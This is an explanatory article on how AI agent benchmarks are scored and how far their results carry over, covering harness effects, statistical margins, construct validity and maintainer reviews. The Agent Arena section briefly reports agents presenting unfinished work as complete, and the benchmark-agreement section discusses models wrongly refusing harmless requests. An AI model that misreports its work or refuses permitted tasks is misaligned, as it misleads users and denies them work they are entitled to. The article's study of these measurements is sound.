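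A grader can raise pass@k by wrongly passing one attempt and lower pass^k by wrongly failing one. If it wrongly failed 5% of a flawless agent's attempts, the agent's pass^8 would be only 66%. ShellBench's figures for repeated success may be too low for this reason. When people checked a sample of its LLM judge's verdicts on single criteria, they agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails, and one failed criterion fails the whole attempt. The criteria are also strict. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right venue, but 518 failed solely because they did not name the required source files.

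### How far chance can move a score

Even a perfectly consistent agent would score differently on another set of tasks of the same kind. If it attempts each of N tasks once and succeeds at a rate p, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N).

This comes to about 14 points either way for a score of 50% on 50 tasks, the size of τ-bench's airline test. It falls to about 10 points with 100 tasks and about 4 with 500. The difference between two models is more certain if both attempt the same tasks, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

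Running each task more often helps only up to a point. With m attempts per task, the variance of the score is

(V + W / m) / N,

where V measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and W how much the result varies between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts reduce only the second part. If an agent always succeeds on the same third of the tasks, W is zero and repeating them adds nothing. If it has a one-in-three chance on every task, V is zero and three attempts per task are as good as three times as many tasks.

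A large number of attempts can therefore make a score look more precise than it is. GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% on ShellBench comes from 4,500 attempts at only 100 tasks. If each attempt had been at a different task, the margin would be 1.4 points. But the model's rates of passing a single attempt, at least one of three and all three imply that V is large, and the margin for other tasks of this kind could be as wide as 7.5 points. ShellBench's top three models were within 1.1 points of one another, so their order is weak evidence of which is best.

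### Easy questions, answered every time

Testing consistency is most revealing on questions that a model can clearly answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

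The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%. All five scored 100% on the lenient measure, which requires only one success per family of related questions.

A model that is right 97% of the time will give four right answers in a row only 89% of the time, even if its errors are independent, so the drop does not mean that these models are unusually erratic. The stricter score expresses the same small error rate in a way that matters to someone who relies on every answer. That rate is probably higher than it would be for easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries.

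More reasoning is unlikely to remove most of the remaining errors. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Kelly and colleagues used questions that need only one reply, so that the results would reflect the model rather than a harness. Evaluators of agents can't avoid the harness this way.

### The same model in different harnesses

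ShellBench ran 18 of its models in the same five harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The table shows the share of attempts that passed.

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
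| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4% | 49.3% | 49.3% | 45.6% | 45.1% |
| Average of 18 models | 44.7% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 42.4% | 42.2% |

GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in the Pi harness and loses to it by 7.6 points in the Claude Code harness. The median model scored 8.3 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. Luck explains some of this, but with 900 attempts for each pairing of model and harness, the best and worst of five equally good harnesses would typically differ by only two or three points on these tasks.

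The harnesses' averages were within 2.5 points of each other, so none was much better overall. A harness's effect came mainly from how well it worked with a particular model. Models did not always do best in their developer's own harness. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse in Codex than in Pi, Hermes or OpenClaw. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which finished in the middle. The study can't show what makes a pairing work, because each harness has its own prompts, tools and way of running them.

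The choice of model usually mattered far more than the choice of harness. Within one harness, the best and worst models were typically 47.9 points apart. Among the five highest-scoring models, however, the typical gap between models was 7.9 points and the typical gap between harnesses was 9.6. Models chosen for their high scores will have similar scores, so this is not evidence that harnesses matter more for advanced models. Still, someone choosing among these five should pay as much attention to the harness as to the model.

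Earlier evidence also suggests that a harness's effect depends on the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, a harness that controls the browser through software, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. In AM-Bench, switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on incomplete requests by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Model rankings from one harness may therefore not hold in another.

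Kapoor and colleagues also compared harnesses designed for a single benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness usually cost less to run.

Some differences came from mistakes. One harness in τ-bench's official software included real test tasks among its worked examples, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded its results. On another benchmark, AssistantBench, the task instructions were to leave the answer blank if unsure, while the harness instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation of why they could not answer, which counted as a wrong answer.

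The model can also change, so evaluators who rerun a test a month later may be testing a different one. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model with a different version under the same name without notice, and that some resellers served compressed versions.

### Standard and best-effort harnesses

Evaluators can run every model in one standard harness or look for the harness that gets the best results from each. The choice greatly affected scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see a record of its recent moves and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them,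 so it had to work out the game again at each move.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model generated about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the change was reasonable because the company uses the same settings in its products, and those settings contain no hints about the games.

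ARC Prize now recognises two conditions in its testing policy. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while the "provider adapter" uses the developer's own features for managing a long history. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's later 100% also came from an adapter.

The main argument for a standard harness is that it makes models' results comparable, because a developer can't gain an advantage by building better software around its model. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. But giving every model the same interface can still favour some of them. For example, a harness that discards private reasoning is a greater handicap for a model trained to rely on that reasoning.

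The argument for a best-effort harness is that a restrictive one can hide what a model can do. This argument is especially strong for dangerous abilities, since an attacker would use whichever harness worked best. But it is hard to decide how much help to allow. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers and search programs. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools. Developers also spend different amounts of time on tuning, so best-effort scores partly reflect the developers' engineering.

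Both kinds of score are useful as long as nobody compares one kind with the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's first article, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness was still very large, but about three-fifths of what the reports suggested.

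A best-effort score better indicates what a finished product or a determined attacker could achieve. To credit an improvement to the model itself, evaluators need to compare models in the same harness, and preferably in several. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by at least 9.8 points in all five of ShellBench's harnesses, so that lead can't be due to one harness that happens to suit it. Its lead over Claude Fable 5.2 in the Pi harness could be due to how well it works with Pi.

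### Reasoning effort and cost

Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before they act. The table shows ShellBench results for the five leading models at their lowest, middle and highest tested settings.

| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 50.5% | 59.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.1% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.6% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
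| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.4% | 59.4% | 56.3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks last of the five models at the lowest reasoning setting and first at the highest. ShellBench's headline scores average the three settings, which puts Astra fourth. The settings are not equivalent across developers, so models all run at "high" still don't do the same amount of reasoning.

Of the 19 models, 18 did better at their highest reasoning setting than at their lowest. In 2025, however, Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their models were older, and the high setting for Claude models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. If the true benefit was small, chance alone would have reversed it in many comparisons.

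The effect of reasoning also depends on the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. Oddly, in the standard harness the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning, twice its score at low effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so it is hard to know whether this was luck.

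Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in cost. On ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 1.1 points below GPT-6 Astra but cost an estimated $0.19 per attempt, compared with $1.10. Five attempts with GPT-6.1 Sol therefore cost less than one with GPT-6 Astra, which is useful if the user can reliably check the results. In Kapoor and colleagues' web-browsing test, Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points.

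In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's run cost less at maximum reasoning effort ($26,098) than with no reasoning ($49,791), perhaps because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves. All twelve published GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

Prices also change quickly. By the time Kapoor and colleagues wrote their paper, the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release, so they reported token counts as well as dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best accuracy for its token use on three of eight benchmarks, but the best accuracy for its price on only one.

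## Whether scores carry over to real use

The dental clinic's assistant might pass its test every day, in any harness, and still be little help at the front desk. The test contains one kind of request, while a receptionist also deals with families who want to be seen together, patients who turn up on the wrong day and dentists who call in sick. Unless the test has construct validity, meaning it measures the ability it is named after, a high score is not evidence that the assistant could do this job.

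### Four kinds of evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity, four of which are especially relevant here. Content validity means the tasks cover every important aspect of the ability. Convergent validity means the results agree with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means they agree less with tests of different abilities. Predictive validity means the scores forecast how well a model will do later.

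| Evidence | Human alignment | Acting in environments | Using tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Tasks include unclear requests as well as stated constraints | Some tasks change while the agent is working | Some requests need no tool |
| Agreement | Two honesty tests rank models alike | Tests on different software rank models alike | Checks of calls and checks of results rank models alike |
| Separation | Honesty rankings differ from knowledge rankings | Rankings differ from those on written planning questions | Rankings differ from those on the same questions without tools |
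| Prediction | Users get what they meant | People accept the finished work | Fewer calls go wrong in daily use |

One kind of evidence is rarely enough to show that a test measures the abilities needed in real use. Two equally narrow tests can give similar results, and a test can predict success at work simply because strong models do well at nearly everything.

### What benchmarks cover

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how well their developers had dealt with these questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening with GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445. The experts then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how its tasks and scoring worked, and what evidence supported its claims.

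Most papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with similar ones, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

These percentages depend on the experts' judgement. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also ends in 2024, so it is weak evidence about the agent benchmarks that developers use now.

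In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined the nine coding benchmarks that appeared in the launch reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only two, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, appeared in all three reports. One researcher, with help from a language model, read the publication that introduced each benchmark and noted the ability the benchmark was said to measure.

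One benchmark's announcement had too little information to analyse. Of the other eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual explicitly named the ability being measured, so the researcher had to infer it for the rest. Six of the eight reported a single measure of success, usually the share of tasks passed. Berndt and colleagues point out that passing tests may be evidence of skill at writing code, but not at understanding requirements, designing a system or reviewing somebody else's work.

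The study is preliminary and did not audit how developers had validated their benchmarks, so it shows gaps in their reporting but doesn't prove any benchmark invalid. It also found that only two of seven benchmarks recorded how difficult each task was. Without difficulty ratings, a reader can't tell whether a model with a 60% pass rate fails mainly on hard tasks or on easy ones too.

The benchmarks for all three abilities have gaps in coverage. IFBench leaves out semantic constraints, few of OSWorld 2.0's tasks change while the agent is working, and BFCL hardly tests whether a model reports its results faithfully.

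### Whether tests of the same ability agree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested agreement and separation directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and compared the resulting model rankings. Eight benchmarks either barely distinguished the models or ranked them unreliably, which left 48.

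Knowledge benchmarks agreed with one another on how models ranked, as did reasoning benchmarks, but a knowledge benchmark often agreed just as well with a reasoning benchmark. Benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often agreed weakly within their own group, and some pairs ranked models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders.

The researchers also tested this on individual questions. They used a simple form of the model of test performance in which success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted it once with a single ability score per model and once with a separate score for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted answers they had held back:

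ΔAUC = AUC(separate scores) − AUC(one shared score).

AUC is the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A difference near zero means one score describes both benchmarks about as well as two scores do.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Both on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both on reasoning | 0.016 |
| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
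| Both on refusing harmful requests | 0.021 |
| Both on wrongly refusing harmless requests | 0.010 |
| One on each kind of refusal | 0.062 |

Separating knowledge from reasoning helped no more than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests, however, needed separate scores, because models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. This fits the earlier account of propensities, in which too much or too little caution can spoil a result.

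Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ, for example, is meant to measure social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly, and the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a commercial model.

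When safety tests agree only weakly, a model's score on one is poor evidence about its score on another. The tests of cheating showed the same problem. Weak agreement doesn't always mean that a safety test is bad, because "safety" covers many behaviours, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

### Whether the three abilities are distinct

Desai and colleagues used only single-turn tests, so their results don't show whether using tools is a different ability from acting in an environment, but they do show what a study of agents would have to rule out.

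One possibility is that a general factor explains most of the variation, because some models are simply better at most things. Suppose a tool benchmark and a desktop benchmark have a correlation of r₁₂ = 0.85, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with a measure of general ability, g. The correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is

(r₁₂ − r₁g × r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²)) = (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19 ≈ 0.21.

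The two tests would then have little in common apart from general ability, despite their high correlation. Desai and colleagues did not make this adjustment but suggest it for future work. Their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and across that range the larger models will probably score higher on most capability tests. Abilities are easier to tell apart among models of similar strength, such as the leading models whose IFBench scores differed widely.

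How a test is graded can also make two abilities look more or less alike than they are. In Desai and colleagues' analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared score format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. For example, the model rankings from one multiple-choice refusal test were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests graded by an LLM judge. Programs usually grade tool calls and final states, while LLM judges or voters usually grade alignment, so a difference in rankings across the three abilities could come from the graders.

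A better design, which psychologists have used since 1959, measures every ability by every method. If evaluators graded both tool use and honesty with both a program and an LLM judge, the abilities would be distinct to the extent that

r(tools by program, tools by judge) > r(tools by program, honesty by program).

In words, two methods of measuring tool use should agree better than one method applied to two abilities.

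Customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench make it hard to measure each ability separately because every task needs all of them. In a simplified model, the chance of passing is the chance of understanding the customer, times the chance of making the right tool calls, times the chance of following the company's rules. An agent with chances of 95%, 95% and 80% passes about 72% of the time, and so does one with 80%, 95% and 95%, even though the first is weakest at following rules and the second at understanding customers.

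Ritchie and colleagues tried to locate such faults by reading failed attempts at 150 tasks in their simulated computer-parts shop. They arranged the causes in five levels: tool use, planning, adapting to surprises, keeping track of the facts, and common sense. Weaker models failed mostly at the first two. One, asked to find loyal customers with urgent support tickets, entered "gold", the loyalty tier, as a customer ID. Stronger models failed more often on common sense. A customer looking for a graphics card mentioned that her name "under my account should be set to Sarah Kim", and GPT-5 mistook this for a request to change the name on the account.

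This suggests that, on the same benchmark, weak models can be limited mainly by tool use and strong models by understanding people. It doesn't prove that the levels are separate abilities. A model that fails at the first tool call never reaches the steps where it could misunderstand the customer, so the sequence of steps in a task explains some of the order of the levels. The researchers also work for Surge AI, which built the shop, and they describe the pattern without giving failure rates for each level.

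On this evidence, the three abilities are useful headings for designing tests, but a score under one heading does not isolate that ability.

### Passing tests and producing acceptable work

Software is a good place to test whether scores predict real use because projects already have people who decide whether to accept a change. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary.

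METR therefore divided every approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. The adjusted approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

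The study used models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave them a single attempt, and did not let them respond to comments as human developers do. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The study also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. This probably overstates the gap somewhat, since OpenAI later found many tests that rejected correct fixes. A correction based on a small sample made little difference to METR's result.

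FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tries to build the maintainer's standards into the test. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' own maintainers wrote the tasks and rubrics, spending more than 40 hours on each. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet before the maintainer would merge it. Others, such as readability, only affect the score:

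score = 0 if any blocker fails; otherwise, the weighted share of criteria met.

Programs check whether the agent's code change works and stays within its intended scope, and an LLM judges its style. Tests the agent writes must fail on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault.

In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see identical text, so an ordinary test of the program's output would have passed the code. But a later change to the function could send the first line somewhere else without the rest. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the code scored zero.

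Opus 4.8 led the first results with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. That works out to about 87% on the easiest 50, so the overall score depends heavily on which tasks a developer includes. Cognition reported each model's results at its best reasoning setting.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in the comparison. This score is not comparable with the June results, which used an earlier version of the benchmark. It may also differ from the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Under the first version's rules, an acceptable change can earn less than full marks, so that share would be at least as high as the score.

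FrontierCode comes closer to maintainers' real decisions than tests alone do, but its graders still only predict those decisions. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of changes that their projects had accepted, so one maintainer's blockers may not represent a whole project. Cognition reports far fewer grading mistakes than on SWE-bench Pro, but outsiders can't easily check this because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info". The most direct check would be to have maintainers who didn't write the rubrics review a sample of passes and fails without seeing the scores.

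### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Companies can also measure how often agents finish the work that employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, counting tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

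These are real tasks, so there is less doubt that they resemble researchers' work. But they are not a random sample of it, because researchers choose what to hand over, presumably tasks they expect an agent to manage. The success rate will understate agents' improvement if researchers hand over more ambitious tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn which tasks to avoid. A fixed benchmark does not have this problem, which is a good reason to use both kinds of evidence.

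The success rate also shows why claims about capability need to come with claims about reliability. In September, OpenAI announced in its earlier *Research acceleration* report that it had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some tasks of that length and still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks it receives. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

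### Estimating effects from real sessions

Agent Arena randomly assigns a model to each session and measures success on its users' own tasks. In one week it recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code and 10.8% involved research.

The original version, from June 2026, combined five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages
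- whether the agent made corrections that the user accepted
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether the agent tried to call a tool that did not exist

For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with a baseline in which every model has equal weight. Suppose model A handles half of the sessions and succeeds in 60% of them, while B and C handle a quarter each and succeed in 50% and 40%. The plain average is 52.5%, but it counts A too heavily. Arena can correct this by giving each session the weight

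w = q / p,

where p is the chance that its model was assigned and q is the model's share of the baseline, here one third. The weighted average is 50%, so A's effect is +10 points. Arena then averages the effects across the signals, with more weight on recent sessions.

Random assignment is a major strength because differences between users and tasks even out as sessions accumulate. The interpretation still assumes that approval reflects good work, but users may approve work they can't check, including unfinished work that an agent presents as complete. It also assumes that users who give feedback resemble those who don't, or at least differ from them in the same way for every model.

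Two of the signals can mislead because they apply only after something has gone wrong. An agent that makes many trivial mistakes may recover faster on average, and so score better on recovery, than one that makes only a few mistakes that are hard to recover from, although most people would prefer the second agent. Random assignment does not fix this, because it makes the sessions comparable but not the mistakes that occur in them.

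The effects are also relative. If stronger models join the platform, the baseline rises and an unchanged model's effect falls. Visitors to a public website may also bring different tasks than staff at a hospital or a bank would. In November 2026 Arena updated the signals and introduced a new index, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

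Many benchmarks use tasks whose results a program can check, but much real work can't be checked this way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, benchmark scores will become a worse guide to usefulness as models improve. This is plausible because developers can easily train models on tasks where a program supplies the reward.

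METR's study supports part of the claim. Models did much worse by maintainers' standards, which are more open-ended than a set of tests. The evidence that the gap was growing is weaker. Maintainers' approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

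Other results point the other way. OpenAI's success rate on real research tasks doubled in seven months, although tasks that researchers delegate are probably better defined than research in general. The variation within OpenAI's tasks also doesn't fully fit the claim. Agents did worse at code for running models, which is fairly easy to test, than at monitoring training runs, which seems to need more judgement. On ComplexIF, models did far better on the criteria that LLM judges assessed than on the format constraints that a program checked. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

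Whether a gap is growing can also depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If success rises from 40% to 80% on verifiable tasks and from 20% to 50% on open-ended ones, the gap widens from 20 percentage points to 30, but the open-ended rate rises from half of the verifiable rate to more than 60% of it. There is good evidence that models do worse by open-ended standards in software, but not that the gap is growing.

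### Designing tests closer to work

*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) proposes four principles for agent benchmarks. Tasks should have real business or industrial value, be written or specified by experts in the field, and be neither too easy nor too hard for the best models. The results should help diagnose faults rather than give only an average.

The first two principles improve coverage, but expert time is expensive, and FrontierCode needed 40 hours of it per task. The fourth would help with customer-service tests, where a single score doesn't show whether an agent misunderstood the customer or broke a rule. Steunebrink also classifies rubric criteria by what they examine, how the grader checks them, how they count towards the score and where they came from. A developer could use this classification to see, for example, that an LLM judge checks every honesty criterion.

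He recommends testing rubrics against human judges and with control submissions, whose correct verdicts are known in advance. FrontierCode already uses similar controls. Each task's author writes a deliberately wrong solution designed to pass and a correct one that differs from the reference. If the wrong solution passes or the correct one fails, the rubric needs revision.

The principle of choosing tasks that the best models sometimes fail helps compare those models, but it conflicts with the aim of representing real work, which also includes easy tasks and some that no model can do. This choice can change a score substantially. On FrontierCode, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest third of tasks and about 87% on the easiest. Developers could keep a difficult set for ranking models and add a random sample of real tasks, whatever their difficulty, to estimate how much of the work a model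 can do.
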